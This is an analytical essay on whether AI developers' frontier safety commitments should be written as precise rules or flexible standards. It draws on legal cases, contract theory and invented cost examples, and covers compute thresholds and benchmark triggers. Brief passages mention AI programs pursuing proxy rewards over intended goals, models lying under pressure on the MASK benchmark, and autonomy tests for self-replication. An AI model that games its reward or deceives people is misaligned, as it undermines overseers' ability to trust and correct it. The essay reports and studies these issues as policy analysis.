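# Rules versus standards in drafting AI safety commitments

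## What rules, standards and safety commitments are

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will check its most capable models for severe risks, and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks centre on conditional promises. If a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, the developer will add protections or hold the model back until they exist. The drafter has to decide how much of each promise to settle in advance. A promise to act once a model scores 80% on a named biology test settles almost everything, while a promise to act once a model gives an amateur significant help leaves people to work out later what counts as significant.

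Lawyers have argued about the choice between rules and standards since at least the nineteenth century. A rule's content is set before anyone acts. Under a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, drivers know in advance what counts as speeding, and a police officer needs only a radar gun to check. A standard's content is decided when someone applies it to a case. Under a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, an officer or a court decides afterwards whether 60 was too fast for the road and the rain. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) also distinguishes them by timing, to compare their costs.

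### Two railway crossings

Within seven years, American courts applied both a rule and a standard to the question of how careful a driver must be before crossing a railway line.

In the first case, *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman*, a train had killed a truck driver, Nathan Goodman. A railway building hid the line from him until he was about twenty feet from the first rail. He had slowed to five or six miles an hour, and the train was going at least sixty. A jury found for his widow, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 1927. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes conceded that juries generally decide what due care requires, but wrote that where the right conduct is clear, the courts should lay it down "once for all". He held that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is near must stop and get out of the vehicle. Holmes called this duty a standard of conduct, but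 in the vocabulary above it is much closer to a rule, because drivers could know from then on what the law required of them.

Lower courts soon applied the duty to John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois. Pokora had stopped his truck, looked and listened, but box cars on a side track blocked his view and he heard no bell or whistle. When he drove onto the main line, a passenger train hit him. The trial judge found him negligent without letting a jury decide, and the Court of Appeals affirmed, relying on *Goodman*.

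In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that getting out of the truck would have helped Pokora little. A train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds, so a driver who walks forward, sees an empty track and walks back may still be hit as he crosses. Pokora also had no good place to leave the truck. On the side track, the box cars might have rolled into it, and from the kerb, the walk would have been too long for his observations to be useful. Cardozo agreed that Goodman's widow should have lost, since Goodman had eighteen feet of clear view and failed to look. But he limited the duty to get out and left unusual crossings to a jury's judgment.

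Holmes wanted drivers to take care, but the duty he set was both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. It was over-inclusive because it applied even where following it would not serve that purpose. Pokora, for example, would have been no safer if he had climbed down. It was under-inclusive because it allowed some careless driving. A driver could get out, look, climb back in and cross without listening, and so comply with Holmes's words while taking very little care.

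Every rule covers some cases it shouldn't and misses some it should. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, used the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, which bars some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. Similarly, a "No dogs allowed" sign in a restaurant excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear. Drafters can try to fix this by writing more and narrower rules, but Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, pointed out that this makes the rules less certain, because with separate ages for voting, drinking, driving, contracting and marrying, people start to dispute which rule covers a borderline case.

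Schauer added that people have a rule only if they follow its terms even where those terms seem to give the wrong answer. Precise wording is not enough, a point drafters easily overlook. If the restaurant's owner admits every dog that seems harmless, the sign is a rule of thumb and the owner is applying a standard of harmlessness. The same is true of a developer who sets aside an exact numerical threshold whenever a model above it seems safe.

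Cardozo thought courts should be especially slow to frame fixed duties where no background of experience exists, because such duties are "rules artificially developed, and imposed from without". Developers of advanced AI have very little customary practice to draw on, which counts against early rules. The same lack of experience also weakens the case for standards. Jurors could judge Pokora because they had driven across railway lines themselves, but few people have a comparable sense of what reasonable care with a dangerous model is.

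### Between the two forms

Real provisions fall on a scale between rules and standards. Holmes's duty combined the two, since "get out" is fixed but deciding whether the driver can otherwise be sure takes judgment. Kennedy described the scale by how mechanically an official can respond. At one end, the law lists easily recognised facts and sets the response, as with legal capacity at twenty-one. At the other, a directive names the law's purpose, such as good faith, due care or fairness, and the official measures the facts against that purpose. *Surveying the "Forms of Doctrine" on the Bright Line Balancing Test Continuum* places hybrids in the middle, such as exceptions, escape hatches and lists of factors to weigh.

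A provision can also become more like a rule or more like a standard after it is drafted. Schauer's example is American law on insider trading, where Section 16 of the Securities Exchange Act uses exact figures (six months, 10 per cent) and Rule 10b-5 forbids any "device or artifice to defraud". Judges might gradually make the vague provision more precise by deciding cases under it, and loosen the precise one by refusing to apply it where it defeats its purpose, until the two worked alike. Schauer hoped that this does not happen, but if it does, drafters have much less control than they think.

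Kennedy found broad agreement on the merits of rules. They restrain officials from deciding on improper grounds, such as bias or corruption, and they let people know in advance when the state will intervene. The drawback is the misfit described above. A legislature that sets the age of majority at twenty-one requires officials to treat some mature people as immature. It accepts these errors because it expects officials to make worse ones if they judge each person's maturity directly. Supporters of standards expect direct judgment to do better, and they value the fit between the decision and the case. Sullivan (1992), in *The Justices of Rules and Standards*, used this disagreement to interpret divisions on the US Supreme Court.

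Schauer put more weight on power than on predictability, which he thought its defenders often overstate. A rule gives more power to the person who wrote it and less to the person who applies it. Choosing between a rule and a standard therefore also means choosing whether to trust the drafter, who does not yet know the facts, or the decision-maker, who does.

### The parts of a safety framework

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, when METR updated its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (2025)*, twelve companies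 had published frameworks, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

The basic design is an if-then commitment. Anthropic (2026) described its original policy in those terms, under which the company would bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of a model if the model exceeded certain capability levels, for example in biology. It grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and beyond largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models they would apply to.

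A full commitment has more parts than an "if" and a "then". The trigger is the condition that brings the promise into force, and the test is how the developer finds out whether a model has met it. The safeguard is the protection that the developer must then have in place. The consequence is what happens while the safeguard is missing, such as a delayed release or a halt to training. An escape clause lists the circumstances in which the developer may depart from the promise, and a revision clause governs changes to the text. A drafter can write each of these in either form, as an invented promise about biological weapons illustrates:

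| Part | As a rule | As a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model answers 80% of a named set of virology questions correctly | The model could significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon |
| Test | The developer runs the set ten times before each release and counts the best score | The developer assesses the model with suitable methods at suitable times |
| Safeguard | A filter blocks 99% of a fixed list of 1,000 harmful requests | Protections make misuse unlikely |
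| Consequence | The developer does not release the model until the filter passes | The developer delays release for as long as the risk warrants |
| Escape clause | The developer may depart for 30 days at most, on a government's written request | The developer may depart in exceptional circumstances |
| Revision clause | Changes need a board vote and take effect 60 days after publication | The developer updates the text as its understanding improves |

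The rules in the left-hand column are easy to check but also easy to get wrong. A model might reach 80% by recalling textbooks and be useless in a laboratory, which makes the trigger over-inclusive. Another might score 70% and still talk an amateur through the one step that matters, which makes it under-inclusive. The standards in the right-hand column avoid both faults, but they give an outsider almost nothing to hold the developer to.

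A commitment can combine features of rules and standards. OpenAI's trigger for biological risk, in the version that METR compared, depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. The word "meaningful" leaves room for judgment, but the 2021 baseline is fixed, so it does not shift as newer models make earlier models' help look ordinary. Microsoft said that it chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility while the science is young, whereas xAI and Magic rely much more on quantitative benchmarks.

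METR's counts also show which parts companies are more willing to include. All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision, while nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

### The company on every side

The legal debate over rules and standards assumes that different people write, follow and apply the law. In *Goodman*, the Supreme Court set a duty for drivers, who had no hand in its wording. When the duty worked badly, an injured man could challenge it before judges who had no stake in his case, and they narrowed it in public and gave reasons. An AI developer, by contrast, writes its own safety framework, decides whether its model has met the trigger, and can amend the text. It also bears the commercial cost of a strict reading.

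This weakens the usual case for rules. Rules restrain the officials who apply them, but here the company is both the official and the party under the rule. In Schauer's terms, a rule moves power from whoever applies it to whoever wrote it. Inside a company, these may be the same executives, who wrote the rule two years before facing a launch date. Such a promise can still bind them if it is harder to amend than to keep. Anthropic hoped its policy would work this way on its own staff, and reports that having to meet its third safety level pushed it to build better filters for content related to chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's account of its own conduct, and we can't tell from it what Anthropic would have built without the policy.

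When a developer applies a safety commitment to itself, making an exception to the wording deserves more suspicion than extending it. By contrast, Schauer observed that an official who lets a guide dog past a "no dogs" sign seems to claim less authority than one who stretches the sign to turn away a bear. A developer that adds safeguards to a model its trigger missed is mostly spending its own money. One that exempts a model its trigger caught, on the ground that the model is not really dangerous, has chosen the interpretation that a company in a hurry would want, even if that interpretation is correct.

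Governments have started to take over part of the outsider's role. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers. The California statute lets each developer define its own thresholds, so how much the state can enforce depends largely on whether the developer writes its commitments as rules or standards.

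## Deciding between a rule and a standard

Economists and legal scholars have long compared rules and standards by their costs. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) gave an early version of this analysis. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) adapted its list of costs to the work of government agencies, and Kaplow focused on when each cost is incurred. The basic analysis assumes an author who wants the best result for society and an official with no stake in the case. An AI developer with its own safety framework fits neither description, but the basic analysis is still a useful starting point because much of the choice does not depend on trust in the developer.

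### Paying to write or paying to apply

Diver's main example is a 1959 US Federal Aviation Administration rule that barred anyone aged sixty or over from piloting commercial flights. He supposed that the aim was to retire pilots once the expected cost of their accidents exceeded the cost of replacing them, and he compared three texts that might achieve it. The first sets the age limit of sixty. The second bars any pilot who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. The third and longest is a set of tables that disqualify pilots with certain combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

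Diver wanted a text to be transparent, accessible and congruent. By transparent he meant that everyone concerned understands the words in the same way, not that information is disclosed. A text is accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted. The age limit is very transparent, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. The unreasonable-risk text sounds close to its author's aim, but people will disagree about what it means. The tables may be objective and accurate, but they take a lot of work to use.

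Fixing one of these faults tends to create another. If the agency lets healthy sixty-year-olds keep flying, it has to define "healthy". "Reasonably healthy" is vague. A requirement to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear, but it has little to do with the job.

Diver therefore proposed comparing total costs, under headings he took loosely from Ehrlich and Posner. People comply more readily with a precise text because they can tell what it requires and expect officials to notice violations. A precise text usually takes more work to write, since the author has to study its likely effects and any co-authors have to agree on exact lines. It takes less work to apply, because fewer disputes arise and officials settle them faster. Both forms produce errors, since the author of a precise text may draw the line in the wrong place and an official may misread a vague one. An author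 can amend a bad line, but Diver pointed out that amendment is costly and that the losses continue in the meantime.

How much each drawback matters depends on the subject. Officials who handle many small cases need precision. Diver studied penalties at four agencies, and the one with the largest caseload, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, had the most transparent penalty standard. Precision also helps against conduct that is easy to hide, such as unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. Where a single wrong classification has very serious consequences, Diver expected sensible drafters to prefer flexible or intricate formulas. He also expected looser wording for licensing standards, because licensing officials have to predict something complex and do so fairly rarely.

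A decision to release a powerful model resembles a licensing decision. Developers make few of them, mistakes in either direction are serious, and the right choice depends on what people will later do with the model. All of this favours a standard. But the assessment takes place inside a company, where a lapse is easy to hide, and this favours a rule. Diver's distinction between external and internal rules also supports both options. He thought agencies could safely leave instructions to their own staff vague, because they train and supervise the people who follow them. A safety framework is both an instruction to staff and a promise to the public, so wording that works well for the staff may give the public nothing to check.

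In Kaplow's analysis, the choice between a rule and a standard depends largely on how often the provision will apply. With either one, somebody has to work out what careful conduct is. A legislature that sets a speed limit does this once, whereas under a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, each driver does some of the work on every journey and a court does it again after an accident. The more often a provision applies, the more work a rule saves. People are also more likely to act on a rule, since they can find out more easily what it requires.

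Kaplow separated this question of timing from the question of detail, and did so again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997). Diver's medical tables are a complex rule, and a standard can be crude if the people who apply it look at only one or two facts. Much of the over-inclusiveness that critics blame on rules therefore comes from the simplicity of those rules. A drafter whose threshold catches harmless models can keep the rule and add conditions to it, if the extra accuracy is worth the extra work.

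### Choosing the proxy now or later

Companies face the same choice when they write contracts. In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, Scott and Triantis (2006) tried to explain why companies so often choose vague terms. In a database of 24,965 contracts, about 17 per cent contained a "best efforts" term and 53 per cent a "reasonable" one, although contract theorists had predicted that firms would avoid terms that a court cannot easily verify.

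Scott and Triantis started from the fact that a court never observes performance directly, but relies on proxies, which are measurable facts that stand in for what was promised. If a contract calls for a widget weighing ten pounds, the parties have chosen the proxy while drafting, which Scott and Triantis call the front end. If it calls for a widget of merchantable quality, they have left the choice to a court in litigation, the back end, and the court may weigh the widget or look at something else. The parties pay for back-end work only if a dispute arises, and only for the situation that occurred.

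In *Bloor v. Falstaff*, for example, the brewer Falstaff had bought the distribution network of another brewer, Ballantine. It owed a royalty on each barrel sold for six years and had promised its best efforts to keep sales high. When the seller sued, the judge had to decide what sales best efforts would have produced, and he used the sales of two comparable brewers, Rheingold and Schaefer. The parties had saved effort by not choosing a comparison when they signed the contract, but they then had to litigate the question.

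*Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil* (1975) shows the opposite risk. The contract tied the price of jet fuel to the price of one kind of crude oil listed in *Platts Oilgram*, a trade publication. The listed price was easy to check, and the arrangement worked until the government regulated oil prices after the crisis of the 1970s and the listed price stopped tracking the market. The court declined to pick a replacement. Scott and Triantis suggested that the contract could have named the index "or any other appropriate index", which would have let the court substitute another. Without that permission, a drafter can't predict what a court will do. In *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group* (1980), the judge rewrote a failed price formula although neither side had proposed an alternative.

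They advise fixing the proxy in advance if it will stay accurate whatever happens, and leaving it open if the best proxy depends on events. Leaving it open works best if those events happen before the promisor has to act. If the promisor has to act while things are still uncertain, a court's hindsight gives it little guidance and may even be a drawback. Developers face both situations. When they assess a finished model, they know what kind of model it is and which tests are current, so an open term can guide them. Protection against theft of a model may take years to build, and a promise of "appropriate" security gives little guidance to the people who have to start building it now.

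Scott and Triantis also argued that vague terms make gaming harder. Baseball teams rarely pay players for each home run, because a player might then try for home runs when the team needs something else. They are more likely to pay bonuses for broad honours, such as All Star selection. Similarly, a seller who knows a court will check a widget's weight may buy a biased scale, but one who doesn't know what the court will check may find it simpler to make a good widget.

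This defence of standards depends on someone other than the developer choosing the proxy. A developer with a vague trigger usually chooses its own tests, and may choose them after seeing how the model performs. It therefore knows what it will be judged on, so the vague term makes gaming easier.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The units can stand for any kind of loss, including staff time, needless delay and harm to the public.

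Suppose a developer needs a trigger for biological risk. A rule based on a test score costs 20 to write, because the developer has to find out which score indicates danger, and 1 per assessment to apply. A standard costs 5 to write and 12 per assessment to apply, of which 8 is for experts to weigh the evidence and 4 is the average cost of their mistakes.

If the rule's errors always cost 2 per assessment, the rule would cost 20 + 3n over n assessments and the standard 5 + 12n. The standard would cost less for a single assessment (17 against 23), but the rule would cost less in total from the second onwards. After ten assessments, the rule would have cost 50 and the standard 125. This saving over repeated use is the usual economic case for rules.

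But a test score becomes less reliable as models change. Suppose the rule's error costs 2 at the first assessment, 4 at the second, 6 at the third and so on. Over n assessments, these errors cost n² + n. Adding 20 for writing the rule and 1 for each time it is applied brings the rule's total cost to 20 + 2n + n².

| Assessments | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 | 28 | 29 |
| 5 | 55 | 65 |
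| 8 | 100 | 101 |
| 9 | 119 | 113 |
| 10 | 140 | 125 |

The rule is now cheaper than the standard only for two to eight assessments. Using the rule more often still helps its case, but only if the assessments happen before it goes stale. If ten developers shared the rule and each applied it once in the same month, the error would still be 2 each time and the total cost would be 50, compared with 140 for one developer applying it to ten successive models. A threshold shared by several companies therefore has a better economic case than one that each company writes for itself.

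Amending the rule also helps. If the developer spends 10 to amend it after the fifth assessment, and this resets the error to 2, the total for ten assessments falls from 140 to 100 (20 to write the rule, 10 to amend it and 35 for each run of five assessments). A second amendment, with runs of three, three and four assessments, would lower the total only to 94, and a third would raise it to 96. The best interval between amendments depends on how quickly the rule becomes outdated and how much an amendment costs, and a drafter may have some idea of both.

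The example also suggests when to put off writing a rule. Suppose a danger may never appear, and the developer will make either five assessments or none. Writing the rule costs 20 either way. If p is the probability that the assessments take place, the rule costs 20 + 35p on average and the standard 5 + 60p, so the rule is worth writing only if p is above 60 per cent. On this reasoning, Anthropic's decision to leave its higher safety levels largely undefined in 2023 was sensible.

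### When the company is the judge

The error of 4 per assessment under the standard is for experts with no stake in the answer, but their employer may want to launch the model. If self-interest adds 3 to the cost of each assessment, the standard costs 5 + 15n, or 155 after ten assessments, compared with 140 even for a rule that nobody has amended. The rule costs less for two to eleven assessments.

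This comparison assumes that the developer obeys the rule even when it is badly out of date. By the tenth assessment, the rule's errors cause a loss of 20 each time, and the staff will have good arguments for ignoring it. If they do, they are applying a standard, and self-interest causes losses again.

The company also writes the amendments. If the bias of 3 gets into the amended text and affects all five later assessments, it adds 15 to the total.

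| Cost of ten assessments | No self-interest | Self-interest adds 3 to each affected assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 125 | 155 |
| Rule, never amended | 140 | 140 |
| Rule, amended after the fifth | 100 | 115 |

The amended rule is still the best option, but the bias in an amendment could well be larger than the bias in a single judgment, because one favourable sentence applies to every later model. In this example, a biased amendment is better than leaving the old rule alone if the bias adds less than 8 to each later assessment. If it adds more than 11, even the self-interested standard is better than the amendment.

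A company may also be selective about which errors it corrects. It soon notices when an old rule delays a harmless model, since the delay costs it money. It has much less reason to look for dangerous models that the rule fails to catch. If half the rule's errors are of each kind and the amendment corrects only the delays, the total for ten assessments is 125, compared with 100 for an amendment that corrects both kinds equally. Errors in the last five assessments account for 55 of the 125, and 40 of that 55 comes from dangerous models that the rule missed. The rule would be more accurate overall, but most of the remaining losses would fall on the public.

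Amendments still have an advantage that the figures don't include. If the developer publishes both versions, anyone can compare them and ask why the wording changed, whereas a lenient judgment under a standard may leave the text unchanged. That advantage shrinks if amendments become routine. If a company rewrote its rule before every assessment after the first, with a bias of 3 in each new version, the loss would be 167. This is more than the loss under the self-interested standard, and the rule would restrain the company no better.

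### Why a company might tie its own hands

A company may have reason to limit its own freedom to decide later, even though it will know more by then. Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* why governments should sometimes do this. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better for society if nobody built houses. People would stay away if they believed the government would never build flood defences there. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will find it best to protect them, so they build. The government makes a reasonable decision at each stage and ends up with houses and flood defences it would rather not have.

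Economists call this time inconsistency. The best plan today includes a step that will no longer look best when the time comes to take it. The background paper for the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics described the problem as affecting many policy decisions, including tax rates and monetary policy. Stokey (2003) emphasised in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it does not require a greedy government or a divided society, and can arise even when all households have identical tastes.

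A developer's safety commitment has a similar structure. The company benefits when it publishes a promise to hold back a dangerous model, because staff may be more willing to work there and governments may be less inclined to intervene. By the time such a model exists, the company already has these benefits and can only lose by holding the model back. Outsiders can foresee this, so they will discount a promise to do whatever seems best at the time, since the company would do that without promising anything. To be believed, the company has to give up some of its freedom to choose later.

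Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when the government departs from them, and said the rules should be slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. They suggested, as one possibility, that new rules of monetary and fiscal policy take effect only after two years. That delay would be too long for AI developers. In the example above, an unamended rule does worse than a self-interested standard after eleven assessments, and a busy developer may assess that many models in two years. A shorter delay still helps if it lasts past the launch that makes the company want to change the rule.

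Economists have also studied how much freedom to give up. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) considers someone deciding how much to save. This person has reason to keep their options open, because they expect to learn later how badly they need the money, but also has reason to limit them, because they expect to be tempted to overspend. Nobody else can tell a real need from a temptation. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. If large needs do not become rare too abruptly, the person should be free to save any amount above that minimum. If temptation is strong compared with how much needs vary, the best minimum is so high that it leaves no choice.

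A simple limit works because the direction of the temptation is known. The saver will be tempted to save too little, so a ban on saving a lot would achieve nothing. A developer is usually tempted to test too little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to need 4, 8 or 12 weeks of testing, and that only the developer can tell which. Each week too many or too few counts as one unit of loss, and the total is the sum over the three cases.

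Suppose three models ideally need 4, 8 and 12 weeks of testing. If the developer has full discretion and stops two weeks early each time, it tests for 2, 6 and 10 weeks, a total error of 6 weeks. A fixed rule of eight weeks has a total error of 8 weeks, because it tests the safest model for four weeks too long and the riskiest for four weeks too little. A minimum of four weeks, with discretion above it, reduces the error to 4 weeks. It corrects the shortest test and leaves the developer free to test riskier models for longer. But if the developer would stop six weeks early, full discretion has a total error of 16 weeks. The best minimum is then eight weeks, which the developer would never choose to exceed, so it works like the fixed rule.

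A drafter can therefore keep a standard and add a minimum requirement, such as a shortest allowed testing period or a list of tests the company must always run. Outsiders have to be able to observe whether the company meets the minimum, or the company will be tempted to bend that too. The minimum can also become outdated, though perhaps more slowly than a precise threshold, because it only has to rule out the worst choices.

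### Where the assumptions fail for AI developers

The theory of contracts relies on courts, even imperfect ones. Scott and Triantis imagined a seller who has promised a widget with a premium veneer, which costs $200 more to make than an ordinary one. A seller found in breach owes $400, but the court catches a seller who used the ordinary veneer only 75 per cent of the time. The seller will still keep the promise as long as the court wrongly penalises an honest seller less than 25 per cent of the time. Cheating then raises the chance of owing $400 by more than 50 percentage points, which adds more than $200 in expected damages and so outweighs the $200 saved.

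Courts do not ordinarily apply the text of a safety framework. A company that breaks its framework mainly risks criticism, lost customers and resignations, and vague text also reduces these risks because critics struggle to prove a breach. If the seller's penalty were $100, even a court that never made a mistake could not make the premium veneer worthwhile. Likewise, even if outsiders can detect every breach, that is not enough when the company loses less by breaking its promise than by keeping it.

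A framework that lets the developer interpret its own vague trigger also uses an arrangement that Scott and Triantis rejected for contracts. They noted that the parties know best which proxy to use once events have unfolded, but that by then each has an interest in the answer. They therefore left the choice to the parties at signing or to a court later. Such a framework lacks a counterparty as well. Each side of a commercial contract has a lawyer to object to terms that are too loose, but nobody has to sign a safety framework on behalf of the public.

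*Rules and Reversibility* argues that judges who apply precise rules have little incentive to ask whether current conditions still justify them. When judges are neutral, this is a rule's main weakness over time. Developers do have an incentive to ask, at least when the rule stands in their way. An outdated rule that delays a launch will therefore get attention whatever the framework provides, so the drafter should worry more about outdated rules that let models through.

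Standards in AI safety commitments also lack precedent, which makes them more precise in the courts. When a judge decides what "best efforts" means, later courts and companies can rely on the decision, and the drafters don't have to do any more work. If a developer decides privately that a model's help to amateurs is not "significant", outsiders don't learn how it interprets the word. The next assessment starts from the same vague text and may reach a different result without anyone noticing. A developer could get some of the benefit of precedent by publishing its reasons and treating them as binding on later assessments, which is close to writing a rule one case at a time.

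The hardest assumption to replace is that someone can put numbers on the costs. Nobody knows how much harm would come from releasing a model that helps someone start an epidemic, but it would far outweigh the cost of drafting. If missing a dangerous model cost 10,000 in the invented units, the 20 to write a rule and the 8 to apply a standard would hardly matter. The drafter would need to know whether a rule or a standard is more likely to miss such a model, given who will apply it. Diver thought that costly errors called for flexible or intricate texts, which is good advice if the judge is neutral. But if the company is the judge, flexibility adds a risk, because the most dangerous models may also be the most valuable, which would make the company most eager to release them.

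The stakes therefore don't settle whether to use a rule or a standard, but they make it more urgent to limit the company's judgment or give the decision to someone else. Until someone else can judge, a developer has good reason to set at least a minimum requirement in advance, even where an honest expert would do better without one.

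## Writing a numerical trigger

A developer that wants a trigger outsiders can check will usually look for a number. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, a score on a test, the time since the last round of tests, and the model's pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts text. All of these are proxies for risk. For example, a model trained with a great deal of computing power is more likely to be dangerous than one trained with little.

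*The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Winter and Bullock, 2024) describes how such proxies fail. A rule-maker has a purpose but writes the rule about something easier to identify, and the rule works only while that proxy tracks the purpose. Careless drafting can separate the two from the start, and new technology can separate them later even if the text stays the same. The name comes from AI research, where a program rewarded for a proxy goal may pursue the proxy and neglect the goal its designer intended. Companies can behave similarly, because once a number decides whether a launch goes ahead, staff have a reason to change the number without changing the model.

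### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers plan it before they start, so they know early whether a rule will apply to them. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and, according to the National Law Review, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. President Biden's executive order on AI had used the 10²⁶ figure in October 2023, almost two years before California's governor signed the bill.

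A compute threshold can become outdated within two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. Because the estimate is uncertain, the table also shows a slower rate.

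| Years later | Operations for the same capability, at sixfold a year | At threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

The training compute needed for the capability falls below even the EU's line after about fifteen months at the sixfold rate, and after just over two years at the threefold rate.

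How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to prevent a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, a fixed compute threshold becomes more under-inclusive every year. If the purpose is to cover whichever companies are in the lead, the threshold could last longer, as long as those companies keep using more compute. California's purpose is closer to the second, since its Department of Technology has to advise on keeping the definitions aimed at developers who are "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

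The line now fits that purpose poorly too. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), relayed a clarification that the figure includes training after pretraining. Models below the line are not "frontier models" under the California statute. Anthropic probably remains a "frontier developer", because one model above the line is enough and its largest may well be above it. But duties that apply to each model, such as publishing a transparency report, would not cover the models below the line.

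The disclosure also showed how little outsiders can check. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed that one group of Claude models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to pretrain, worked out what would have to change if the true figure were a quarter of that. The unit was part of the difficulty, because older chips typically perform twice as many operations in an 8-bit number format as in a 16-bit one. The same training run can therefore be above or below a threshold depending on which is used, so a drafter who sets a threshold in operations should specify the number format.

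A developer can also stay under a compute threshold honestly, by getting more capability from each operation. Epoch AI, a research group, noted that some kinds of training produce more capability per unit of compute than others. The clearest example is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length. Developers can also train a small model on text written by a larger one. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate such text, while California's definition mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not text generation.

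In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) drafted a limit on the compute that companies use to make models more capable. They wanted a definition that would still work if companies relabelled their activities to avoid it. They erred on the side of inclusion because they thought it much worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to count work that doesn't. They rejected the simplest robust definition, which would cover everything an AI company does, partly because it would leave companies no way to use spare compute for safety.

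Lawmakers have different ways of keeping thresholds up to date. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms have improved, and the European Parliament or the Council can object. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no such risk. Crossing 10²⁵ floating-point operations therefore creates a presumption that either side can challenge, so an error in the number does less harm.

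California has only a slower way to change its threshold. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covers. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments replaced that power with a yearly report to the Legislature, the first due by 1 January 2027. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria and badly on the third. Any change then needs a new statute, and at the sixfold rate, the threshold falls behind by another factor of six with each year of waiting.

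A drafter who expects that kind of delay could write the decline into the text, so that the threshold falls sixfold every January unless someone decides otherwise. After three years, however, it would be below 5 × 10²³ and would cover many small developers. A revenue condition like California's would exempt most of them.

### Benchmark scores

A test score is a more direct sign of danger than an operation count, because it measures something the model can do. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, adopted such a trigger in 2024. If one of its models scored above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a public set of competitive programming problems, Magic would add a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities to its policy before going much further. Anyone with access to a model could run LiveCodeBench on it. But the benchmark's maintainers keep adding new problems so that models can't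 simply have memorised the answers, and 50 per cent may be harder or easier to reach on one edition than on the next. Magic also said that it would use private benchmarks with private thresholds, which outsiders cannot check.

xAI's framework of August 2025 applies its numbers to the finished system, safeguards included. To release a model, xAI requires it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, and to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a benchmark called MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can run the MASK test on a released model, but not the test on restricted queries unless xAI shares them. The MASK limit is also a good example of a clear number with a weak link to its purpose. xAI adopted it to reduce the risk that people lose control of a model, yet a model that lied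 in 49 per cent of the cases would pass.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a pass mark for autonomy. If a model succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks, Anthropic would treat it as showing early signs of an ability to replicate itself, and would bring in its third level of safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the pass mark with a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint leads to further evaluation and faster preparation, but doesn't automatically bring in the stricter safeguards. The trigger still includes a number, but a standard now governs the decision to bring in those safeguards.

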